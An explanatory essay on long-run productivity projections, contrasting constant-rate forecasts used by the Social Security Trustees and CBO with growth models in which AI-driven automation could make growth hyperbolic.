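# Constant-rate productivity projections and the possibility of hyperbolic growth under automation

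## Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A constant-rate productivity projection forecasts long-run economic output by assuming that productivity will grow for decades at its average yearly percentage rate from some past period. Budget offices use such projections to estimate future tax revenue, pension costs and public debt. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, so the method has a good record. However, several growth models imply that the percentage rate would rise if machines took over most of the work of production and research. An economy could then use its extra output to build more of the inputs that raise output, which it cannot do while the scarce input is people. In the strongest version of this feedback, output follows a hyperbola, a curve whose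 formula reaches infinity on a finite date.

### Two measures of productivity

Productivity measures how much an economy produces relative to the inputs it uses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, distinguishes two main measures. Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, so its growth is the part of output growth that the measured inputs do not account for. Economists usually attribute TFP growth to technology and efficiency, though the Bureau also includes economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between uses.

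One line of growth accounting, which goes back to a 1957 article by the economist Robert Solow, connects the two:

growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth of labour composition

Here α is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital, and labour composition means the skills and experience of the workforce. Using income shares as weights requires assuming that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

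The Bureau of Labor Statistics' release *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts labour productivity growth in the American private nonfarm business sector at 2.2% in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, capital per hour 0.9 and labour composition 0.4 (the parts don't sum to the total because of rounding). Between 1987 and 2025, labour productivity grew by an average of 2.0% a year and TFP by 0.9%. A projection that holds "productivity growth" constant therefore has to specify whether the constant rate is for labour productivity or TFP, since the first is about double the second. The equation is also only an accounting decomposition. It counts a firm's purchase of a robot as capital, so automation can raise output per hour while measured TFP barely moves.

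### The feedback exponent

People sometimes describe constant-rate projections as a "linear extrapolation of growth rates", which can be misread as a straight-line forecast of the level. The forecaster holds the growth rate constant, so the level grows exponentially, doubling every 35 years at 2%. Its path looks straight only on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. If the growth rate instead rises along a straight line, the level eventually exceeds any exponential but stays finite at every date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, the level follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

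A single equation covers the main possibilities. Let A be the level of productivity, with A = 1 today, and let g₀ be today's growth rate:

dA/dt = g₀A^(1+ε)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g₀A^ε. The feedback exponent ε therefore fixes how the growth rate responds to the level already reached. To solve the equation, move the powers of A to one side and integrate, which gives A^(−ε) = 1 − εg₀t, and so

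A(t) = (1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε)

When ε = −1, the solution is A = 1 + g₀t. This is linear growth, in which A rises by the same amount every year and so by a falling percentage. As ε approaches 0, the solution approaches e^(g₀t), which is exponential growth at a constant percentage rate. Values of ε between −1 and 0 give curves that bend upwards while their percentage growth rate declines (ε = −½, for instance, gives a quadratic). When ε is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate rises with the level of A, and the bracket in the solution shrinks to zero at t = 1/(εg₀), where A diverges.

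Ord writes r for 1 + ε, so growth is exponential when r = 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses r for a measure of the returns to research effort, but the threshold is also 1. Progress fades when r is below 1, holds steady at 1 and accelerates above it.

Exponential growth is thus a single case in a continuous family of growth paths, which is why economists call it a knife-edge case. A constant-rate projection can be too low or too high. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that it has been too high for American TFP. They find that, with TFP in 1947 set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. Growth was therefore about 2.5% a year at the start, 1.25% after 40 years, when the level had doubled, and 1% after 60. An exponential trend fitted to the years 1947 to 1983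 overshoots TFP from 1984 to 2019, but a linear trend does not.

That result bears less directly on output per hour, because firms invest more as TFP rises, so labour productivity curves upwards even when TFP grows linearly. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) extended the linear model into the distant future and found that yearly gains in living standards keep getting larger while the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The 2026 test also compares only two curves, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject curves that bend upwards less than the exponential.

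### A worked example at 2%

Suppose an economy's productivity initially grows at 2% a year, with continuous compounding. If ε = 0.5, the growth rate is 2% times the square root of productivity relative to its starting level, and under this formula productivity approaches infinity as year 100 nears.

| Year | Linear (ε = −1): level, growth rate | Exponential (ε = 0): level, growth rate | Hyperbolic (ε = 0.5): level, growth rate |
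|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20, 1.7% | 1.22, 2% | 1.23, 2.2% |
| 50 | 2.0, 1.0% | 2.7, 2% | 4.0, 4% |
| 90 | 2.8, 0.7% | 6.0, 2% | 100, 20% |

The exponential and hyperbolic curves are almost identical after a decade. After half a century the gap is large but not implausible, since fast-growing countries have exceeded 4% growth. Most of the difference appears in the last few decades.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the time to the first doubling as (1 − 2^(−ε))/(εg₀). By this formula, the hyperbolic economy first doubles in 29.3 years, compared with 34.7 for the exponential one. Each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the second takes 20.7 years and the third 14.6. Infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 100 years, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. *Financial bubbles* (2014), an article on speculative markets, describes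 a simpler version in which a population starts growing at 2% and its growth rate doubles whenever the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, for a total of 69.3 years.

The size of ε matters at least as much as its sign. With an initial growth rate of 2%, the level diverges after 50 years if ε = 1, but after 500 years if ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the level after 50 years is 2.9 times its starting value, compared with 2.7 times under exponential growth. A constant-rate projection would therefore remain nearly accurate under weak positive feedback over any horizon a budget office cares about.

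Early data are a poor guide to whether an economy's growth is linear, exponential or hyperbolic. Jones and colleagues calculate that an observer would need about ten years of data to tell linear from exponential growth at 2%, if each reading has a random error of 1% and the two paths must lie two standard errors apart. Telling the exponential from the hyperbola with ε = 0.5 would take about twelve years. Both figures understate the wait in practice, because the calculation assumes that the observer knows the starting growth rate exactly and that errors do not accumulate.

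### Level effects, growth effects and explosions

A productivity boom can permanently raise output without changing the exponent or even the long-run growth rate. Economists call this a level effect. Suppose a new technology makes every worker 10% more productive and firms take ten years to adopt it. Measured growth rises from 2% to about 3% for a decade and then returns to 2%, but output stays 10% above its old path.

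A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. An early version of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent because it raised global growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Growth after a one-off rise to a new constant rate is still exponential, and it can keep output higher than accelerating growth would for a long time. Steady 3% growth from today would keep output above the hyperbola in the table until about year 58. During the first ten years of a boom, the statistics alone could not distinguish a lasting rise to 3% growth from the slow adoption of a technology with a 10% level effect.

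The growth rate can also keep rising instead of settling at a constant level. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of such growth explosions. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate increases without bound but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

Their example of Type I is an economy where machines perform every task in making goods, so output is proportional to capital, Y = AK. If the economy invests a share s of its output, capital grows at the rate sA less depreciation. Output grows at that rate plus g, the growth rate of A. Since A rises exponentially, so does sA, the main term in the growth rate. The revised survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), interprets A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If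 A is constant, the number of machines grows exponentially, no matter how large A is. If A rises, the number of machines might double in one year, triple in the next, and so on.

Type II occurs when the feedback exponent is positive. Aghion and colleagues derive it from full automation of research, where better technology increases the resources that produce better technology. Their simplest equation for it is the one above with φ in place of ε. Writers who forecast a technological "singularity" have not always made clear which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues interpret the computer scientist Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction as Type II, and think the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the date around 2045, seems to have expected Type I.

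The two types differ in their long-run behaviour, and Type II growth is not necessarily faster over a human lifetime. Suppose growth starts at 2% and the rate rises by 2% a year (2.00%, 2.04%, and so on). The level is then an exponential of an exponential, which is a Type I path. It reaches 5.6 in year 50 and 156 in year 90, compared with 4.0 and 100 for the hyperbola, which doesn't overtake it until year 94. Ord shows that, as long as feedback is continuous, paths of this kind occupy a narrow band between exponential growth and the curves that diverge. They satisfy equations such as dA/dt = A log A, where the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, not with a power of it.

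### Where the formula stops applying

Davidson's list of objections to models of explosive growth includes their prediction of infinite output, which nobody expects. This objection would be decisive if the models had to hold right up to the moment output becomes infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and found that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues recalled the forecast and noted that world population was still finite. Johansen and Sornette fitted a similar curve in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got a date of 2052 give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. They also noted that the growth rate of world population had already peaked in 1970, some 80 years before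 the projected singularity.

Ord treats the divergence as physicists often treat a singularity, as a sign that some process the model leaves out must take over before that date. Exponential models have a milder version of the same problem. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they run short of food, but biologists still use the exponential model for the hours in which it fits.

One such missing process is delay. Each round of feedback takes time, because someone or something has to design, build and deploy a better machine. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level cannot reach infinity by that date, however large the gains per round. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for a fixed delay of any length. In their model growth still outpaces every exponential, so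 the delay turns a Type II explosion into Type I. Ord thinks a less extreme sequence is quite plausible, in which rounds get shorter until they reach the minimum while each adds a constant percentage. Growth would then accelerate for a while, settle at a much higher constant rate, and finally taper off as the technology approached its limits.

How much the acceleration matters depends on limits of that last kind, as the 2% example shows. With a ceiling at twice today's productivity, the hyperbolic economy would reach it in year 29 and the exponential one in year 35. Hyperbolic growth would have risen only to 2.8% a year by then, so hardly anyone would notice the difference. With a ceiling at a hundred times today's level, the hyperbolic economy would reach it in year 90, after its growth rate had risen to 20%, and the exponential one in year 230. The dispute is therefore over whether ε could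 become clearly positive, and how far output could multiply before delay, scarcity or physical law slowed its growth.

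## How official projections set long-run productivity growth

Almost all agencies that project public finances over several decades set the exponent ε from the previous section to zero without estimating it. They average past growth, adjust the average for expected changes, and hold the result constant. The US Social Security trustees publish enough of their calculations for a reader to reproduce their figure by hand.

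### The Social Security Trustees' 1.63%

The Social Security Trustees report every year on whether the funds that pay American retirement, survivors' and disability benefits can meet their costs over the next 75 years. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) explains how the Trustees choose their growth rates. They use total-economy productivity, which is real GDP divided by all hours worked. This measure of labour productivity covers government, charities and housing as well as business, and it grows more slowly than the business figures quoted earlier.

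The actuaries start with average productivity growth from one business cycle peak to the next. Employers are slow to adjust their workforce, so output per hour tends to drop below trend on the way into a recession and rise above it in the recovery. An average from a slump to a boom would include part of that temporary swing and overstate long-run growth.

| Business cycle | Total economy, % a year | Nonfarm business, % a year |
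|---|---|---|
| 1969–73 | 2.64 | 2.97 |
| 1973–79 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 1979–90 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| 1990–2001 | 1.84 | 2.25 |
| 2001–07 | 2.18 | 2.61 |
| 2007–19 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| All six cycles | 1.60 | 1.88 |

The Trustees do not simply extend the 1.60% growth rate into the future because, according to the actuaries, some of that growth came from people leaving farms, where the average worker's productivity has recently been about 44% of the average for the whole economy. Each such move raises national output per hour even if no farm or factory becomes more productive. Agriculture's share of hours worked fell from 3.7% to 1.4% between 1974 and 2024, so it cannot fall by another 2.3 percentage points. The actuaries therefore choose a future growth rate for each sector and combine them, assuming that employment stops shifting between sectors.

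For nonfarm business, the Trustees start with the 1.88% average over six cycles and round it up to 2.00%, because the longest run of good data, from 1959 to 2024, gives 2.03%. Farm productivity grew by 3.83% a year over the past half-century, but much of that came from large corporate farms replacing small family ones. The Trustees expect this shift to slow, and they assume the same 2.00% for farms as for other businesses.

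Official projections assume zero productivity growth for government and nonprofit institutions because of how their output is measured. Few of their services have a market price, so the national accounts value them by what they cost to provide. Within each branch of government, real output is hours worked multiplied by average hourly pay in a base year, which makes output per hour a constant. If software let a benefits office process the same number of claims with half the staff hours, this method would show the staff's output falling by half and their productivity staying the same. The small productivity gains in the historical data (0.16% a year for government since 1974) come from employment moving between lower-paid and higher-paid branches.

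Nearly all of the household sector's output is the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which involves no hours of work. The actuaries assume that the sector's output grows at the same rate as total output.

That leaves the weights. The Trustees fix nonfarm business at 75% of GDP, farms at 1% and households at 7%, so government and nonprofits make up the remaining 17%. If P is the growth rate of total-economy productivity, then

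P = 0.75 × 2.00 + 0.01 × 2.00 + 0.07 × P + 0.17 × 0

and so P = 1.52 / 0.93, or 1.63% a year.

The result is very close to the plain historical average, but it depends on a few judgements. If the actuaries had kept 1.88% for business and farms instead of rounding up to 2.00%, the same calculation would have given 1.54%, about 0.1 percentage points a year lower. The fixed weights are easier to defend, since nonfarm business has stayed near 75% of GDP for fifty years. But weights can change. Farming's share of GDP fell from 3.3% in 1973 to 0.7% in 2024, while its productivity grew about twice as fast as that of other businesses.

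### What the range covers over 75 years

The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) applies the 1.63% from 2032 onwards, after an average of 1.61% between 2025 and 2031. Its "low-cost" alternative assumes faster growth, which helps the trust funds, and its "high-cost" alternative assumes slower growth. Small differences in growth rates compound over a lifetime, so the table below converts the three long-run rates into levels, as if each applied for the full 75 years.

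| Alternative | Growth, % a year | Years to double | Level after 75 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost | 1.33 | 52 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate | 1.63 | 43 | 3.4 |
| Low-cost | 1.93 | 36 | 4.2 |

The most favourable case ends only about 56% above the least favourable one. Past American productivity growth has varied more than that. According to the actuaries, total-economy productivity grew by 2.78% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.28% a year from 1973 to 1995. Over 75 years, those rates would multiply productivity by 7.8 and 2.6 respectively. The Trustees could fairly reply that neither rate lasted 75 years, and that the range for a long-run average should be narrower than the range for the shorter periods within it.

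A more basic limit is that each alternative assumes a constant growth rate from 2035 at the latest. The range covers uncertainty about that rate, but includes no case in which growth keeps rising or falling. If growth started at 1.63% and followed the hyperbola with ε = 0.5 from the previous section, productivity would stay inside the Trustees' range for about 36 years. After 75 years, it would be about 6.5 times its starting level and growing by more than 4% a year.

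### What the Trustees assume about AI and wages

The actuaries describe an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention such as electricity that spreads through most industries and prompts further inventions. They cite a 2025 study in which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that AI could raise productivity growth substantially over the coming decade. But they find no agreement on how large the effect will be or how long it will last. They conclude that a temporary boost would help lift growth from its recent slow pace to the higher long-run average that the Trustees already assume.

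The actuaries treat AI as support for the Trustees' assumption of 1.63% annual productivity growth, but they don't raise the assumption because of it. This makes sense if growth would otherwise continue at the 1.20% a year of the slow period after 2007, since AI would then have to add 0.43 percentage points just to reach 1.63%. The economist Robert Gordon, whom the actuaries cite, doubts that new inventions will match those of 1920 to 1970. If he is right about everything except AI, the projection depends on a boost from AI. But productivity has grown by an estimated 1.80% a year since 2019, already above the assumption, and a boost on top of that pace would push growth beyond the long-run average. The actuaries avoid this implication by giving little weight to the years since 2019, when the pandemic produced a jump in productivity, then a moderation, then a fall.

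The projections also assume a path for workers' share of GDP, which matters because Social Security gets most of its income from a tax on earnings. Labour compensation, including the income of the self-employed, averaged 62.1% of GDP from 1969 to 2019 and 60.4% over the last business cycle in that period. The Social Security Administration estimates it at 58.0% for 2025. In the intermediate projection, it rises to 61.2% by 2035 and stays there. It rises even in the high-cost projection, to 60.5%.

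The recovery in labour's share from 58.0% to 61.2% makes total labour income 5.5% larger for any given GDP, which adds about half a percentage point a year to labour income growth in the first decade. It probably explains most of the gap between the 1.76% yearly growth in real wages that the Trustees project up to 2035 and the 1.14% they project afterwards. As with productivity growth, the Trustees expect a return towards a historical average. This assumption is more vulnerable to automation, because a technology that replaces workers could raise output per hour while lowering labour's share. None of the three alternatives combines fast productivity growth with a labour share that stays at its 2025 level or falls.

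### The Congressional Budget Office's method

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, works from total factor productivity (TFP) rather than output per hour. CBO (2026) says in its January outlook that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. As CBO economist Betz (2025) explains in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, the office projects the economy's maximum sustainable output with a Solow-type growth model. The model's main inputs are the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock, and potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector.

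In a Solow model, investment can't keep growth going indefinitely, because each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. Capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, a state known as balanced growth. Put that into the growth-accounting equation from the previous section, leave out changes in workers' skills, and labour productivity grows at g = TFP growth + αg. Rearranged, this is

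g = TFP growth / (1 − α)

With a capital share of one third and TFP growth of 1% a year, output per hour grows by 1.5% a year. If TFP grows at a constant rate, output per hour therefore does too, and the TFP assumption determines the long-run projection.

Betz says that CBO sets long-run TFP growth with a weighted average of the past 25 years. Analysts then add the effects of anything that differs significantly from those years. The average already reflects typical levels of research spending, immigration and road-building, so only unusual changes need a separate estimate. For example, CBO calculated that an extra $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending, paid for by cutting other spending, would raise real GDP by 0.12% in 2034. It also made two opposing adjustments for the surge in immigration of the early 2020s. More scientists and engineers would slowly raise innovation, while a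 younger and less educated workforce would hold TFP down for about five years.

These adjustments allow for some feedback, since CBO counts changes in research investment as changing TFP growth. But the staff estimate each adjustment separately and add it on. The basic model has no loop from output through research back to TFP, so nothing in it could make ε positive.

CBO first added an adjustment for AI in its February 2026 projections, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* gives the size of the adjustment as 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, which makes output 1% higher in 2036. The AEI, another think tank, reports the same figure for 2026 to 2036. CBO's own summary lists faster productivity growth from wider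 use of generative AI among several offsetting factors, including slow growth of the labour supply as the population ages.

The boost from AI doesn't stand out in CBO's totals. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow by 2.1% a year until 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036, because output per worker will grow more slowly. So the projection includes both a boost from AI and a decline in productivity growth over the same decade. The boost is about as large as the amount the Trustees added by rounding 1.88% up to 2.00%.

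Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told an interviewer that a forecast written now should include a bigger boost than 0.1 points, the Columbia Gorge News reports. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI's contribution will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and leave GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. After adoption is complete, growth returns to its trend, apart from a lasting 0.04 points that arise because the sectors most exposed to AI also tend to have faster productivity growth. AI therefore raises the level of GDP but barely changes its long-run growth rate. Penn Wharton starts from the tasks that generative AI could affect, which it puts at 40% of current GDP, and a calculation of this kind has no further gains to count once firms have adopted AI for those tasks.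 It could produce a rising growth rate only if AI also sped up the discovery of new technology, or if the set of tasks AI can do kept expanding.

### How far forecasters disagree

The Trustees and CBO use much the same national data and reach different long-run rates. The Social Security Administration compares its assumption with CBO's March 2025 projection, made before the AI adjustment, in which total-economy productivity grows by about 1.32% a year from 2035 to 2055. CBO's central projection was thus almost identical to the Trustees' pessimistic alternative. (The columnist Fox, in *One way to ease the U.S. debt crisis*, cites a CBO baseline of 1% a year from May 2025. That figure appears to be for TFP, so it doesn't contradict the 1.32%.)

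The President's Office of Management and Budget was at the high end, projecting 2.41% for 2035, well above the Trustees' most optimistic case. Two private forecasters, S&P Global and Moody's Analytics, projected 2.04% and 2.13% for nonfarm business over roughly the same two decades as CBO, close to the Trustees' 2.00%. All these forecasters have access to the same historical data, but they differ over which years to average and how much of the recent past to treat as unusual.

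Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK government's official forecasts, has had to revisit its assumption about medium-term productivity growth several times. In November 2025 it cut the assumption from 1.3% a year to 1.0%. The change would lower output per hour by only about 1.5% after five years, but by 14% if it lasted for fifty. Since its creation in 2010, the OBR had mostly been too optimistic. It kept expecting productivity growth to recover towards its pace before the 2008 financial crisis, but the recovery didn't come, and the OBR lowered its assumption to 1.0% only after well over a decade of weak data. Expecting a recovery was a reasonable mistake, since British growth had been fairly steady for decades and a financial crisis looked like a temporary disturbance.

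The European Union's Ageing Report, which the European Commission prepares with the member states, uses a different method because it covers countries with very different levels of income. It assumes that TFP growth in every country converges to the same fixed rate over several decades. A poorer member can grow quickly for a long time while it catches up, so its projected growth rate isn't constant, but the rate changes only because of where the country started.

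### The case for long averages

The agencies have good reasons not to react quickly. Productivity statistics are very noisy. The American Action Forum, a think tank founded by a former CBO director, notes that American productivity growth has averaged 2.2% since 1948 and peaked at 7.2%, yet the longest run at 3% or better lasted twelve months. Statisticians also revise new figures for years after publishing them.

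Even genuine changes in productivity growth have tended to reverse. The Social Security Administration divides the postwar period into four stretches, with total-economy productivity growing 2.78% a year until 1973, 1.28% until 1995, 2.48% until 2005 and 1.36% until 2024. These figures allow a rough test of the actuaries' preference for long averages. In 1995, a forecaster who relied on the previous 22 years would have projected 1.28%, while one who averaged everything since 1948 would have projected about 2.1%. Growth over the next decade was 2.48%. In 2005, a forecaster who expected the internet boom to continue would have projected 2.48%, and the long average would again have given about 2.1%. Growth through 2024 was 1.36%. The long average was closer both times, though in 2005 it was still too high by about 0.8 percentage points a year, enough to overestimate the level of productivity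 by about 16% after 19 years. The test somewhat favors the long average because it uses turning points that people could identify only in hindsight.

The same caution applies to the recent pickup. CSIS puts labour productivity growth at 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022, and argues that much of the rise came from firms shedding workers they had kept on through the pandemic. If so, the rise will fade, and a government that had budgeted for it would have to borrow more. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve also think the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. An agency that raised its long-run rate to 2.4% on three years of data would be taking a large risk, because that rate multiplies productivity by 5.9 over 75 years, compared with 3.4 at the Trustees' rate.

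All of this supports using long averages when growth varies around a stable mean, but a long average will lag behind if the growth rate has a trend. If productivity growth rose permanently by one percentage point, an equally weighted 25-year average would rise by only 0.04 points a year, or 0.4 points after a decade. CBO could shorten the delay by giving recent years more weight or making a further manual adjustment. The Trustees' 50- and 65-year averages respond more slowly than a 25-year average.

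If growth keeps accelerating, a projection based on its past average will always be too low. In the hyperbolic economy of the previous section, which starts at 2% growth with ε = 0.5, an agency that always projected the average growth rate of the past 25 years would expect productivity to rise 1.8-fold between years 25 and 50, but it would rise 2.25-fold. In year 50 the agency would project a 2.25-fold rise over the next 25 years, but productivity would quadruple.

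## Why growth has been steady since the late nineteenth century

The main argument for holding the growth rate constant is that it has hardly changed in 150 years. Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* puts growth in American output per person at roughly 2% a year over that period, which amounts to about a twentyfold increase. Over the same period, factories switched from steam to electricity, mass production replaced workshops, and computers spread to almost every office. A forecaster could have expected any of these changes to alter the growth rate permanently, but none did.

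Jones points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The gain in computing power is about 27 doublings, or one every two years for half a century. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's essay, asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew what would happen to the price of computing would have predicted that growth would stay at 2%.

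The growth rate has been steady only when averaged over long periods. It has varied between decades but shown no lasting rise or fall, and growth theory offers some reasons why.

### Balanced growth and Kaldor's regularities

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified two regularities in industrial economies. As Trammell and Korinek describe them, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate in the long run, and labour receives a roughly constant share of output. Economists have since designed most growth models to reproduce both. In these models, as in CBO's, the economy settles on a balanced growth path, where capital grows as fast as output.

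Capital growth tends to return to the growth rate of output by itself. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output each year and loses 5% of its capital to wear. If its capital is worth two years of output, investment adds 10% to the stock, so capital grows by 5% after wear. If output grows by only 3%, capital becomes larger relative to output, and investing 20% of output adds a smaller percentage to it. Once capital reaches 2.5 years of output, it also grows by 3%, and the ratio stops changing.

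The labour share also stays constant if technology is labour-augmenting, meaning it has the same effect on output as adding workers. Capital and effective labour then grow together, so neither becomes scarcer relative to the other. Trammell and Korinek explain that inventors might favour this kind of technology because of how capital and labour combine in production. The elasticity of substitution between the two (σ), which measures how easily one can replace the other, has been no higher than 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Labour is the scarce input because an economy can accumulate machines but not people, so inventions that augment labour tend to be the most profitable.

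Kaldor's second regularity has held less well than the first. In American private business, capital's share of income averaged 35% between 1950 and 2023 but had reached 42% by the end, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

### The growth of research effort

Balanced growth explains why capital keeps pace with technology, but it leaves open why technology itself should improve at a steady percentage rate. Many economists model this with an idea production function, an equation that relates new technology to research effort and existing technology:

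dA/dt = θA^(1−β)R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, usually measured by TFP, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research effort adds to progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = θR^λ / A^β

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Steady growth therefore requires

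λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

Suppose λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort grows by 4% a year. Technology then grows by 1.33% a year in the long run. If it temporarily grew faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than research effort, and growth would slow again. If it grew more slowly, research effort would rise faster than the difficulty, and growth would recover. In this model, the economy therefore returns to exponential growth for any positive β, not just one particular value, provided that research effort keeps growing at a constant rate.

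With constant research effort, the equation reduces to the one in the first section with ε = −β, so the growth rate declines as technology advances. In the example, if research effort stopped growing, technology growth would fall from 1.33% to 0.44% after 50 years. If growth in research effort slowed to 2% a year, technology growth would be 0.96% after 25 years and 0.82% after 50, eventually approaching 0.67%. Changes in research spending therefore take decades to affect growth fully, which may be another reason why the long-run rate looks so stable.

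*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) tests its title question by measuring research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Philippon reports the paper's finding that the resources needed to keep up this pace had risen by a factor of about 18 since the 1970s. Because the pace had not changed, research productivity had fallen by the same factor.

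These figures give a rough value of β for chips. If the 18-fold rise took 45 years, research effort grew by about 6.4% a year while the number of transistors grew by about 35%. With λ = 1, the steady-growth condition gives a β of 0.18. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore raised the research effort required for the next doubling by about 14%. In the example with β = 3, each doubling of technology raises the required effort eightfold.

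Guzey and colleagues (2021) object that research productivity falls only if progress means percentage growth. The number of transistors each researcher adds per year has risen a lot. Both findings fit the idea production function when β lies between 0 and 1, because each researcher then produces larger absolute gains but smaller percentage ones. The objection is therefore about how to describe the decline, and firms still needed many more researchers to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

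β is harder to estimate for the whole economy. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey methods ranging from naive calculations to Bayesian inference, with TFP among their case studies. Jones and colleagues call the existing estimates from research data rather unstable, noting that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovation and that figures from before the Second World War are usually missing. Still, measured research effort has risen for decades without a matching rise in TFP growth, and a positive β is a natural explanation.

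If this explanation is right, steady growth depended on a steady expansion of research, and the past rate is a guide to the future only if that expansion continues. Research effort can grow faster than the population while the share of people who become researchers rises, but that share cannot rise indefinitely. Philippon lists other sources of past growth that may not repeat, such as the rise in schooling during the twentieth century. He also cites Hsieh and colleagues (2019), who attribute 20 to 40% of labour productivity growth over about 60 years to a better allocation of talent, as women and black men entered occupations previously closed to them. These limits all suggest slower growth. Research effort would instead accelerate if machines could do the research, a possibility discussed in a later section.

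### How automation fitted steady growth

Machines have been replacing workers throughout the industrial era, so a theory of steady growth also has to explain why automation did not raise the growth rate. In a 1998 model, the economist Joseph Zeira treated automation as machines taking over tasks from workers one after another. If spending on each task is a fixed share of total spending (which happens when σ = 1), every task that machines take over permanently raises the capital share α. This also raises growth, by the formula g = TFP growth / (1 − α) from the previous section. With TFP growth of 1%, a rise in α from one third to one half would raise the growth of output per hour from 1.5% to 2%. Under these assumptions, both growth and the capital share should have risen much more than they did over a century of automation.

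Aghion, Jones and Jones resolved this by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with σ below 1. When machines make some tasks cheap, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on those tasks. Automating new tasks therefore raises the capital share, while falling prices for tasks already automated lower it. Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024) added machines that improve over time and, as Jones and Tonetti explain, showed that growth can be balanced even when automation is far from complete.

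Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3 and capital earns 35% of income. If the price of automated tasks halves relative to the price of other tasks, their share of spending falls to about 25%. To bring the capital share back to 35%, machines would have to take over about 13% of the work that people still do, measured by its cost. The capital share stays steady only if the pace of automation matches the pace at which machines improve.

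Computers are a clear example of the second effect. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms have bought far more computing, but its price has fallen faster than the quantity has risen.

Automation also resembles labour-augmenting technology. As machines take over tasks, the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks, so each one gets more labour. When people are equally productive at all tasks, effective labour grows at x/(1 − σ), where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7% for private business since 1950. With σ = 0.3, automation alone would raise effective labour by 2.4% a year, compared with 2.3% in the data. On these estimates, a steady rate of automation produced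 the steady growth.

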